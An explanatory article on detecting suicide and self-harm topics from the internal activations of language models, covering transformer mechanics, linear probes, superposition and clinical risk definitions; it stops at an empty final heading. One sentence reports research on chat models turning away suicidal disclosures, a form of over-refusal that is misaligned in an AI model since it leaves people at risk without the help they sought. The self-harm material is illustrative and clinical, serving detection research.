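# Detecting self-harm and other risk topics from the internal features of language models

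## What is being detected, and where in the model researchers look

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training in conversation. While a model processes a message, it computes many intermediate numbers that users don't see, and some patterns in those numbers grow stronger when the message concerns suicide, self-harm or an overdose. To detect a risk topic from internal features, researchers find such a pattern, measure its strength when the model processes a new message, and use the measurement as evidence of what the message contains. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. Researchers take their definitions of risk from psychiatry, where clinicians still disagree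 about some of them.

### From text to a next-word prediction

Nearly all current chatbots use the transformer, a neural network design from 2017. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. "This commute is killing me" is about five tokens. Each vocabulary entry has its own row in a table called the embedding matrix, and the model looks up the row for each token. A row is a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. In Llama 3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, each vector has 2,048 numbers. At this point "killing" has the same vector in a sentence about a commute as in a sentence about a murder, because the lookup ignores the neighbouring words.

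Context arrives as the vector moves up through the model's layers, of which Llama 3.2-1B has sixteen. Each token keeps one running vector, its residual stream, and every layer reads from that stream and adds to it. The picture goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). A layer makes two additions. Its attention part takes the residual streams of the current and earlier tokens, gives each a weight, and copies a weighted mixture of their information into the current stream, so that "killing" picks up something from "commute". The other part, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each token separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe its units as pattern detectors, each of which writes its own vector into the stream in proportion to how strongly it fires. For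 layer number ℓ, the residual stream h changes like this:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

The formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step that keeps the numbers in a workable range. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) expand the sum to show that the residual stream at any layer equals the original embedding plus everything the layers up to that point have added. Researchers can therefore inspect the running total at any layer.

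Information moves only forward through the text, so the word "me" cannot affect the stream at "killing", which comes before it. Only the final token's stream can draw on the whole message, which is why many studies measure that one.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's stream by another table, the unembedding matrix, to get one raw score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which gives positive numbers that sum to one. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this step as softmax(W · LN(h)), where W is the unembedding matrix and LN is layer normalisation. The model draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again. No step outputs an assessment of the writer's safety. If the model distinguishes a suicidal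 message from a complaint about trains, the difference is in the intermediate vectors and, perhaps, in the words that follow.

### Activations, directions and features

An activation is the list of numbers a model holds at one layer for one token. A message of twenty tokens produces 320 activations in the residual stream of Llama 3.2-1B, or about 655,000 numbers, so researchers need a way to condense them.

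The geometry is easiest to see with activations of only two numbers. Each activation is then a point on graph paper, or an arrow from the origin to that point. A direction is an arrow of length one. Take the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the activation (0, 5). To get their dot product, multiply the matching entries and add the results, which gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 4. This is the projection of the activation onto the direction. A perpendicular dropped from the point to the direction's line meets that line 4 units from the origin. The activation (4, −3) is at right angles to the direction, so its projection is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. An activation that points more than 90 degrees away from the direction has a negative projection.

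Cosine similarity divides the projection by the activation's length. The activation (0, 5) has a projection of 4 and a length of 5, so its cosine similarity with the direction is 4/5, or 0.8. Doubling the activation to (0, 10) doubles the projection to 8 but leaves the cosine at 0.8. A cosine of 1 means two arrows point the same way, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The same is true in 2,048 dimensions.

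Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, score social media posts by projecting the last token's activation onto a self-harm direction derived from labelled posts. The four open models they use have between 16 and 34 layers, and the self-harm direction differs from layer to layer. Cosine similarities between directions average 0.76 to 0.92 for adjacent layers, but only 0.14 to 0.38 between the first and last thirds of a network.

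The best layer depends partly on the detection method. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros got their best results with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, at the last layer or the one before it in every model. A single direction in the activations of Llama 3.2-3B separated one set of posts best at layer 14 of 28. The largest model Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros tested has four billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so late layers may not be best in the far larger models behind commercial chatbots.

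The word "feature" has several meanings. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes features as single neurons, directions, entries in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (a small network that breaks activations into parts), and components of a circuit. Researchers now favour single neurons less because many respond to several unrelated things. This is a side effect of superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) gives the loosest definition, counting any dot product between a fixed vector and the residual stream at one layer and position as a learned feature. This would include a direction chosen at random. Barez and colleagues use a much stricter definition, which requires a feature's activity both to predict the presence of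 a concept and to have a causal effect on how the model expresses it.

Most detection work uses a definition between these, in which a feature is a direction or learned unit whose activity correlates with a recognisable property of the text. Separate experiments are needed to test whether the feature also affects the model's answer.

Even a well-established feature can be misread. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that a larger projection may mean more of the property when the property is gradable, such as loudness. For many other features, the size of the projection reflects how much evidence the text gives for the property, or how salient the text makes it. A high reading on a suicide feature may thus mean only that the text is clearly about suicide.

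### Topic, disclosure and severity

Four invented sentences show why that matters.

| Sentence | Is suicide the topic? | Does the writer reveal their own risk? | How severe is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure: "I have written the letters and I don't want to be here any more" | Yes, though no word names it | Yes | High, since the letters suggest preparation |
| Topic mention: "The novel ends with its narrator's suicide" | Yes, by name | No | Does not arise |
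| Idiom: "This commute is killing me" | No | No | Does not arise |
| Implicit disclosure: "I've found the dog a new home and sorted the paperwork; they'll all be fine" | Only by inference | Probably, depending on context | Unclear, possibly high |

A search for the word "suicide" finds the novel but misses both people at risk. A feature that tracks the topic more flexibly might also catch the letters, but it would still fire on the novel. Severity is a separate question, because two people who both disclose suicidal thoughts can differ greatly in how close they are to acting on them.

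The errors that Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros report reflect the difference between self-harm as a topic and personal risk. On the harder of their two datasets, the probes' false alarms were mostly mental health advocacy, posts that open with a content warning, and accounts of somebody else's crisis. The posts they missed included self-harm posts in figurative language and posts in a legal or news context. The legal and news posts are labeled as self-harm even though they may not be anyone's disclosure, so the label mixes topic with personal risk, and a probe trained on the dataset learns to do the same.

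### The clinical terms

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, and clinicians usually extend the term to include a wish to be dead. *Predicting Next‐Day Passive Suicidal Ideation in At‐Risk Youth* gives the standard division: passive ideation is a general wish to be dead, while active ideation is thinking about taking one's own life, with or without intent and a plan. The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a widely used clinical interview, rates ideation in five steps. The review *Instruments to assess suicide risk* lists them as a wish to be dead, non-specific active thoughts, thoughts that include a method, intent, and intent with a plan. The scale rates behaviour separately, including preparatory behaviour, for which *Suicide Risk Associated with Experience of Violence and Impulsivity* gives the example of writing a suicide letter. In the disclosure sentence, "I don't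 want to be here any more" is therefore on the lowest step for ideation if "here" means being alive, and the letters count as preparatory behaviour.

Self-harm differs from suicidal ideation in that people often hurt themselves to relieve emotional pain, with no wish to die. Intent distinguishes a suicide attempt from other self-harm. *Urgent Psychiatric Consultations for Suicidal Ideation and Behaviors in Italian Adolescents* defines an attempt as self-harming behaviour that causes any damage and involves at least some intent to die. Self-harm and suicidal ideation still occur together often enough that developers tend to handle them jointly. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, name past self-injury and past attempts as the most reliable indicators of future risk, and note that most AI systems have no access to that history.

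*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how these distinctions are applied to real chats. It includes the full instructions for an audit of 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. A second language model applied the instructions, and clinicians reviewed conversations that it flagged but Ash's own classifier had missed. Self-harm needs a flag when it is recent and getting worse, when the person seems to be losing control, or when there are also signs of suicidal thinking. Past self-harm that the person now manages does not need a flag. Passive suicidal thoughts belong to the lower two of four levels, with past thoughts below present ones. They normally reach the upper levels only when there is something more, such as a plan, preparation or a marked escalation.

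Wording alone rarely settles a case under these rules. "This is killing me" is hyperbole when the subject is stress. Not wanting to be here counts as distress about a situation unless something else indicates that the person means being alive. Giving away possessions is a direct warning sign and wrapping things up with an air of finality is an indirect one, but the judge should not flag an isolated ambiguous remark. The judge would probably not flag the sentence about the dog on its own, but would flag it after twenty minutes of talk about being a burden to the family. A score based only on that sentence can't match the correct label in both cases.

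These rules are one team's policy, and four of the six authors work for the company that makes Ash. Others would draw the lines differently. The primary care staff in *Beliefs about and approaches to youth suicide risk screening and triage* disagreed about what "active" ideation means. Some took it to mean having a plan, some having recent thoughts, and some any thought of killing oneself. People with only passive thoughts can also be at risk. *What makes a perinatal woman suicidal?* cites a study of 6,200 American adults in which people who had attempted suicide most often reported passive thoughts only. Saltz and Leibowicz add that a person can move towards crisis and back within a single conversation, so a label may go out of date before the chat ends.

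Disclosures are also rare, so researchers have few real examples to learn from. Clinicians working with Stamatis and colleagues read 600 randomly chosen Ash conversations and found suicidal or self-harm content in six. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and validated 69 as expressions of suicidal thoughts. Agreement among human annotators across all 28 of the study's categories was 0.613, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

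### Why look inside at all

There are three possible reasons to look for risk topics inside the model rather than only in the text of a message. The first is that it takes little extra computation. The activations already exist once the model has processed the text, and scoring one of them against one direction takes 2,048 multiplications and a sum in Llama 3.2-1B, whereas Stamatis and colleagues ran a separate language model four times over every conversation. This makes internal readings attractive as live alarms in products. The second is auditing. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) argues for inspecting suicide-ideation classifiers because they may rely on spurious correlations, and because topics that are scarce in training data, such as racism and immigration, may leave only a weak trace inside the model. The third is that a model's activations may contain information that its answer does not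 reveal, and Barez and colleagues count detecting such information among the main uses of internal analysis. One Ash conversation hints at what a text-only detector can miss. A user had set up a private code of symbols and colours for self-harm and levels of risk, and later wrote only in the code. The product's separate classifier, which had no access to the chat model's internal state, did not react, while the chat model recognised the code and offered crisis resources. The information had evidently reached the chat model's computations, though nobody measured its activations. Finding it there would not by itself have shown that the model used it, because Barez and colleagues treat what a probe can decode as a correlation until an intervention on the activations changes the model's behaviour.

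## Why training produces features nobody designed

Features for topics such as suicide probably form in a language model during pretraining, because they make it easier to predict text. Developers do not write them in. In pretraining, developers start with random parameters, also called weights, and have the model predict the next token throughout a very large collection of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm called gradient descent changes the weights slightly to make the tokens that really came next more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not act as an assistant. A shorter phase, post-training, turns the base model into a chat model.

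### What next-token prediction rewards

Training penalizes each prediction by −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 4.6 for a probability of 1% and 1.6 for a probability of 20%.

Suppose the training text includes a support forum where one person posts, "I have written the letters and I don't want to be here any more", and another posts, "My goodbyes are in their envelopes; living hurts too much". The posts share no content words, but they get similar replies. People express worry or sorrow, ask whether the writer is safe and pass on a helpline number.

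Suppose "Please" opens 20% of the replies to forum posts about self-harm and 1% of replies elsewhere on the forum. A model that treats all posts alike gives "Please" a probability of about 1%, so its loss is 4.6 nats whenever the word opens a reply to one of these posts. A model that distinguishes these posts has a loss of 1.6 nats. It does slightly worse when the reply opens with something else, but its average loss on the first token of these replies is still about 0.43 nats lower. It also has a lower loss on later words like "sorry", "safe" and "call".

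A model could in principle learn to predict what follows a post about self-harm by linking every phrasing to every likely continuation. With 1,000 phrasings and 50 continuations, that takes 50,000 links. If each phrasing instead raises one internal variable, and that variable makes all 50 continuations more likely, 1,050 links are enough. The model also learns the variable's 50 outgoing links faster, because every such post trains them, whatever its wording. A phrasing that occurs only a few times in the training text then needs just one link, to the shared variable, to make all 50 continuations more likely. In a transformer, early layers could write the variable into the residual stream and later layers could read it.

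This argument is about what training rewards, so it can't prove that any particular model has such a variable, but it does suggest which distinctions a model is likely to make. A plot summary may follow "The novel ends with its narrator's suicide", and a complaint about trains may follow "This commute is killing me", so training rewards distinguishing both from the disclosure. But if forum users answer passive and active suicidal thoughts in the same way, training on their replies doesn't reward separating the two, however much the difference matters to a clinician. The sentence about the dog meets with little alarm in ordinary text, so training gives little reward for marking it.

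### From a shared variable to a direction

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents a shared variable as a direction in activation space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write an activation as x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is a feature's direction and each x is how active that feature is. One practical reason they give for expecting this format is that a typical layer begins by taking dot products, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature is a direction. Other formats generally take several layers to decode.

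Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, offer a mathematical account. In their simplified world, a set of yes-or-no concepts determines the next token. The context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but leaves gender open, so the word may be "king" or "queen". The model gives each context x a vector f(x) and each token y a vector g(y), and the probability of y is proportional to e raised to f(x)·g(y). When two tokens differ in only one concept, the softmax total cancels from the ratio of their probabilities:

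ln [p(queen) / p(king)] = f(x) · (g(queen) − g(king))

The same equation holds for "woman" and "man". If the odds of the female word to the male word are the same for both pairs in every context that leaves gender open, the two difference vectors have the same dot product with each of those context vectors. The difference vectors must then be parallel within the space those contexts span, so gender corresponds to a direction in that space.

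Jiang and colleagues have a second argument for cases where the strict requirement of equal odds isn't met. When the context settles a concept, the wrong token's probability is nearly zero. Since the probabilities are exponentials, the relevant dot products must keep growing to bring it that low. For a simplified part of the training problem, they prove that gradient descent then turns all of a concept's difference vectors towards a single direction, with cosines that approach 1. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosines were between 0.97 and 1.00. In LLaMA-2, difference vectors for the same concept aligned more weakly, while those for different concepts were almost perpendicular.

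The argument about gender applies only loosely to suicide risk, because no two words differ solely in whether the writer is at risk, and a disclosure slightly shifts the probabilities of many words. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) also point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the proof covers only the last layer, just before the model computes its word scores, whereas most experiments find the clearest directions in middle layers. Nobody has explained this difference.

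Lee and colleagues also distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version is false. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, and the months in another. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B showed that these models use the circles to solve problems such as finding the day that comes a given number of days after another. A circle needs two dimensions, because two different days can get the same score when they are projected onto one direction.

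The weak version, that some features are represented linearly, is hard to refute because a defender can always say that a counterexample isn't one of those features. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, the location within it, the feature and the dataset for each claim. How researchers define the feature can determine the result. In one experiment they recount, a small model trained on Othello game records seemed to lack a linear representation of black and white pieces, with probe accuracies of 62% to 75%. When the researchers probed instead for whether a piece belonged to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%. Similarly, a model might have a clear linear direction for suicide as a topic but none for the writer's own risk, or the reverse.

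How well a single direction detects self-harm varies between models. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros tested linear probes, which can combine evidence from every dimension, on Llama 3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. On the easier of their two datasets, the probes scored a random self-harm post above a random control post about 97% of the time in both models. Along a single self-harm direction, the average scores of the two groups of posts were 2.08 standard deviations apart in Llama but only 1.18 in Gemma. They conclude that Gemma spreads its self-harm signal over many dimensions. In such a model, a low score on one direction is weak evidence that the signal is absent.

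### More features than dimensions

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model has far more than 4,096 properties of text to track. Elhage and colleagues built a tiny network to find out what happens when features outnumber dimensions. Its input is a list of n feature strengths. Each strength is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list x to m numbers by multiplying it by a matrix W, whose columns are the features' directions, and then tries to reconstruct it:

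x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a learned list of constants. The training error is the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ, the importance of feature i, sets how much a mistake on that feature adds to the error.

With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network gives the two most important features perpendicular directions and doesn't represent the other three. At 80% sparsity it stores four features as two pairs, each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five as the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. Neighbouring corners of the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.31, so a feature active at strength 1 produces a false reading of 0.31 on each neighbour. A negative constant in b can push that reading below zero, and ReLU then sets it to zero.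 The method works as long as few features are active together, which sparsity makes more likely.

Without the ReLU, Elhage and colleagues show, the error behaves like this:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The first sum shrinks as the network stores more features at full length. The second grows whenever two stored features are not perpendicular. In this linear version, there is no benefit to storing more features than there are dimensions. ReLU can make it beneficial because, when only one feature is active, it removes negative interference without adding any error. The network then ignores each feature, stores it in superposition or gives it a dimension of its own, depending on the feature's importance and on sparsity. The changes between these outcomes are abrupt.

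Large models have much more room than a pentagon. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that, if few features are active at once, the number one layer can store in a linearly readable form grows exponentially with its number of neurons. The cost is noise, which is easy to estimate. Two random directions in d dimensions have an average cosine of zero and a typical cosine, positive or negative, of 1/√d. For d = 4,096 that is 1/64, or about 0.016. If 100 other features are active at strength 1, each adds about 0.016 to the reading or subtracts it. Because the signs are random, the total grows with the square root of the count:

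√100 × 1/64 ≈ 0.16

A suicide feature active at strength 1 therefore reads as roughly 1 ± 0.16. The noise would be 0.31 in the smallest model that Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros tested, which has 1,024 dimensions.

An error of 0.16 hardly matters for a common topic, but it does for a rare one like suicide. If the noise follows a bell curve and the alarm threshold is 0.5, halfway between absent and present, about 7 in 10,000 unrelated tokens will set off the alarm by chance. If only 4 tokens in 10,000 concern suicide, false alarms outnumber true ones. Raising the threshold to 0.75 cuts chance alarms to fewer than one per million unrelated tokens, but the detector misses about 5% of the true cases and nearly all the weak ones.

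Features for related topics can point in similar directions. If a grief feature had a cosine of 0.3 with the suicide feature, a funeral notice that activated the grief feature alone could add 0.3 to the suicide feature's reading, nearly twice the typical noise from 100 unrelated features.

### Does a rare topic get a feature at all?

Storing a rare feature does little harm because it seldom interferes with others, but the benefit is also small because it seldom improves a prediction. In the toy networks of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), which had 1,000 features, more frequent features tended to be better represented. Most feature vectors had a length close to either 1 or 0, so such a network is more likely to lack a rare feature than to represent it weakly.

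*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) looked for a frequency threshold in real models. The study took 25 factual relations, such as countries and their capitals, and counted how often the two terms in each pair appeared together in the training text. OLMo-7B consistently formed a good linear representation of a relation once its pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. It made little difference whether a model reached its threshold early or late in training.

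These figures are only a rough guide, because they concern relations between two names rather than topics. By their standard, suicide in general is not rare. If only one token in a million came from discussions of it, OLMo-7B's 2 trillion training tokens would still include 2 million such tokens. But specific ways of expressing risk, such as slang from a small community, a private code or an indirect remark like the one about the dog, may appear too rarely, or get too few replies that reveal their meaning, for training to connect them to the general feature.

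### Self-harm units in a model without safety training

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a useful test because its developers trained it only to predict the next token of web pages, with no safety or chat training. The website Neuronpedia catalogues features that researchers have extracted from the model with sparse autoencoders. One of them, from the attention part of layer 3, is labelled "expressions related to self-harm and suicide" and is active on 0.042% of tokens.

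GPT-4o-mini wrote that label, and there is reason to doubt it. The catalogue shows no example texts for the unit, and the words the unit most promotes include "chunk", "unborn", "invaders", "damn" and "crap". These could fit angry or despairing writing, but they aren't specific to suicide. Neuronpedia labels another unit "terms related to self-destructive behavior and actions", which almost certainly overstates what the unit detects. The unit reads the residual stream before the first layer, where there is no information from surrounding tokens, and the token it most promotes is "destruct", so it probably detects a fragment of a word.

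The two units show that pretraining alone can produce something that an automatic labeller describes as self-harm, but not that GPT-2 small distinguishes a person at risk. *The Pain Axis* (2026) provides better evidence from a neighbouring topic. It extracted a "pain" direction from both base and chat models, and in both the direction separated texts about pain from matched controls, with AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00 (0.5 would be guessing). The direction responds to harm aimed at the model and not to suffering that the user describes, so it would be a poor detector of users at risk. But its presence in base models shows that a model can have a clear direction for an emotionally loaded subject before anyone trains it to be an assistant.

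### What chat training changes

Post-training alters almost every table of weights, but only slightly. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) found that only 2 of the 339 weight tables in Qwen2.5-7B were identical before and after. But in all eight pairs of models it compared, the cosine similarity between a layer's weights in the base model and in the chat model was above 0.99. Small changes in weights can still have large effects on behaviour, so researchers also compare the models' features.

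Some directions in a model's activations survive post-training almost intact. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) trained probes for the truth of simple statements on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and applied them to the chat version. The probes came within four percentage points of the accuracy of probes trained on the chat model itself. The refusal direction, which separates requests that a model declines from those it answers, carried over less well. When the chat model's own refusal direction was added to its activations, it refused all of 100 harmless requests, but with the base model's direction it refused only 8%. Refusal is relevant to detecting risk because Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) found in *Risk and Refusal* that a refusal direction built without any suicide data also predicts which suicidal disclosures a chat model will turn away.

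Chat training may also add features. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B using a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for both models. An entry counts as chat-only if its vector for the base model is close to zero. The paper showed that the usual way of training crosscoders exaggerates the number of chat-only entries, because it can shrink the base vector to zero even when the base model carries the information. A better method still found chat-only entries for several kinds of refusal trigger, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own experiences. The entry for questions about experiences reached an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?" The method can't show whether chat training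 created these features or changed when existing ones become active.

About 40% of the chat-only entries were active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Laubrock (2026) found a similar pattern in *Represented but misread*, which compared six base models with their post-trained versions on judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text and whether a statement was true. In both tasks, probes could read the right answer from the activations, but the models often gave a different one. Post-training made the answers worse on authorship and better on negated statements. For authorship, Laubrock could follow two models through each stage of training. In both, the middle and later layers carried the change at positions after the text, not at the text itself.

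None of these comparisons used messages about self-harm, and the four models Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros tested were all chat models. How much of the self-harm signal exists before chat training is therefore still unknown. If self-harm follows the pattern Laubrock found, a reading taken at the user's last word would mostly reflect pretraining, while a reading taken at the template tokens after it would also reflect how chat training prepares the model to reply.

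## Finding a direction from labelled examples

The most direct way to find a self-harm direction is to run labelled texts through a model and compare their activations. Methods that use labels are called supervised. The mean-difference method subtracts the average activation of control texts from the average activation of risk texts. Logistic regression trains a small classifier, called a linear probe, to tell the two groups apart. Both methods produce a direction, but in some models the probe gives a much stronger signal than the mean difference.

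### From labelled texts to a direction

For either method, researchers collect risk texts and control texts and set some of each aside for testing. They run every text through the model without changing its weights and save the activation at one layer and one token, so each text becomes a single labelled point in activation space. Most use the last token of the text, but *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026) used the last token of the model's reply.

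The mean-difference direction v is

v = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / |μ⁺ − μ⁻|

where μ⁺ is the average activation of the risk texts and μ⁻ that of the control texts. Dividing by the length of the difference makes v one unit long. A new text with activation a gets the score s = a · v.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the activations average (4, 3) for risk texts and (1, −1) for control texts. The difference between the averages is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The risk average scores 4.8 on this direction and the control average scores −0.2. A natural threshold is the midpoint of these scores, 2.3. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) also uses the midpoint. A new text with activation (2, 2) scores 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8, which is above the threshold, so the detector counts it as a risk text.

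Logistic regression gives each number in the activation a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability:

p(risk) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · a + b))

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. With w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −2.3, the text at (2, 2) has w · a + b = 0.5, which gives a risk probability of 62%. An algorithm adjusts w and b to reduce the average of −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct label. Pretraining uses the same loss for next-token predictions. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights, which makes the probe less likely to rely on chance patterns in the training texts. The probability is exactly 50% wherever w · a + b = 0. Those points form a line in two dimensions and a flat boundary in higher dimensions. The direction w is at right angles to this boundary and points towards the risk side.

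A mean difference includes everything that differs on average between the two groups, even if it is unrelated to risk. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that if the texts come in pairs that differ only in the property of interest, the subtraction cancels whatever each pair shares. Most self-harm datasets have no such pairs, so differences in length, slang or layout can affect the direction. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, which used excerpts from six clinical sources on depression. In a pilot, one source stood apart from the other five in the activations of Gemma-3-27B because it consisted of bullet-point lists. The team then had Claude rewrite every excerpt as prose about a third person before computing any directions.

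The two methods also handle noise differently. Suppose that in the two-number example, the texts in each group have a standard deviation of 1 on the first number and 4 on the second, and that the numbers vary independently. The averages differ more on the second number, by 4 against 3, but the second number is a much less reliable guide for any single text. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) proves that, with unlimited data and equal spread in both groups, logistic regression finds the direction

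Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

where Σ, the covariance matrix, describes how the texts in a group scatter around their average. In the example, this formula divides each difference by the corresponding variance, which gives (3/1, 4/16) = (3, 0.25). The probe therefore relies almost entirely on the first number, while the mean-difference direction still leans towards the second.

This correction helps classification, but it can turn the probe away from the direction the model uses. *The Geometry of Truth* tested this by shifting activations so that a model would judge false statements to be true. A score of 1 means the model accepts false statements as confidently as true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, a mean-difference direction learned from statements about cities scored 0.77, and a logistic regression direction scored 0.13. In LLaMA-2-70B, the scores were close, at 0.58 and 0.55. Someone who wants only to detect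 risk thus has reason to prefer logistic regression, while the mean difference may be better for experiments that change a model's behaviour.

### Two measures of separation

AUROC is the chance that a random risk text scores above a random control text. Suppose three risk texts score 4.1, 2.8 and 1.9, and three control texts score 2.0, 0.7 and −0.5. The risk text scores higher in eight of the nine possible risk-control pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no threshold, but it also can't show how many false alarms a particular threshold would cause.

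Cohen's d measures how far apart the average scores of the two groups are, in units of their spread:

d = (s̄⁺ − s̄⁻) / √((σ₊² + σ₋²) / 2)

The bars mark average scores and each σ is a standard deviation. If the averages are 5 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 2.5, d is 2. Dividing by the spread allows comparison between models whose activations have very different sizes. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros found raw gaps ranging from 3.1 in one Llama model to 6,767 in Gemma-3-4B.

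When the scores in each group follow a bell curve, one measure determines the other. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, use the standard result

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A d of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, and a d of 2 to 0.92.

### Self-harm posts in four small models

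Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros applied both methods to four open chat models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They used 200 self-harm posts and 200 controls from X-Sensitive, a collection of posts from X (formerly Twitter), and 600 posts from a second collection, SH-Detection, half of them about self-harm. They recorded the last token's activation after every layer and trained a separate logistic regression for each layer. They used five-fold cross-validation, dividing the posts into five parts and testing on each part in turn after training on the other four.

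The table gives the AUROC of the best probe and Cohen's d for the mean-difference direction at the same layer.

| Model | Layers | X-Sensitive: AUROC | X-Sensitive: d | SH-Detection: AUROC | SH-Detection: d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 0.703 | 0.95 | 0.923 | 2.03 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 16 | 0.808 | 1.26 | 0.952 | 2.06 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 28 | 0.804 | 1.14 | 0.972 | 2.08 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 0.817 | 0.71 | 0.969 | 1.18 |

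On X-Sensitive, the three larger models are too close to rank, since their AUROCs varied by 0.04 to 0.05 between folds.

Held-out testing matters because the datasets are small. Each X-Sensitive probe had 320 training posts and at least 1,024 weights. With more weights than posts, some flat boundary will almost always fit the training posts perfectly, even if the labels are random. The published figures are still probably slightly too high, because Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros chose the best layer using the same folds they used to score it.

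All four models did much worse on X-Sensitive, and how its creators built it explains much of the gap. In *Sensitive Content Classification in Social Media*, Antypas, Sen and colleagues (2024) used lists of keywords and phrases to find posts, including some typical of Reddit posts about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. At least three people judged each post, and it got the self-harm label if at least one said yes and nobody said no. The label covers posts that depict, promote or glorify harm to oneself, so the writer need not be at risk. The posts without any sensitive label came from the same keyword searches, and their most characteristic words include "triggering", "mental" and "depression".

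This helps explain the probes' errors. The posts that caused false alarms, such as mental health advocacy, use the same vocabulary of distress as the self-harm posts. The probes also missed some news items and references to popular culture, which can be labelled as self-harm because they depict it, even if they don't resemble a disclosure. The sentence "The novel ends with its narrator's suicide" could get either label, depending on whether the annotators count mentioning a suicide as depicting it.

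Other methods also score poorly on these labels. Antypas and colleagues measured F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only when a detector finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. The models they trained on X-Sensitive scored at most 50.6 for self-harm, compared with about 90 for profanity. GPT-4o, given no examples, scored 53.2. Agreement among the annotators across all categories was 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so inconsistent labels may explain part of the low scores.

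SH-Detection is easier because its controls can come from any category other than self-harm. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros also describe its yes-or-no labelling as cleaner. An AUROC of 0.97 on this task shows that a linear probe can tell the dataset's self-harm posts from its other posts, but not whether the same probe would separate a disclosure of self-harm from a review of a film about it.

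### High AUROC with a low Cohen's d in Gemma

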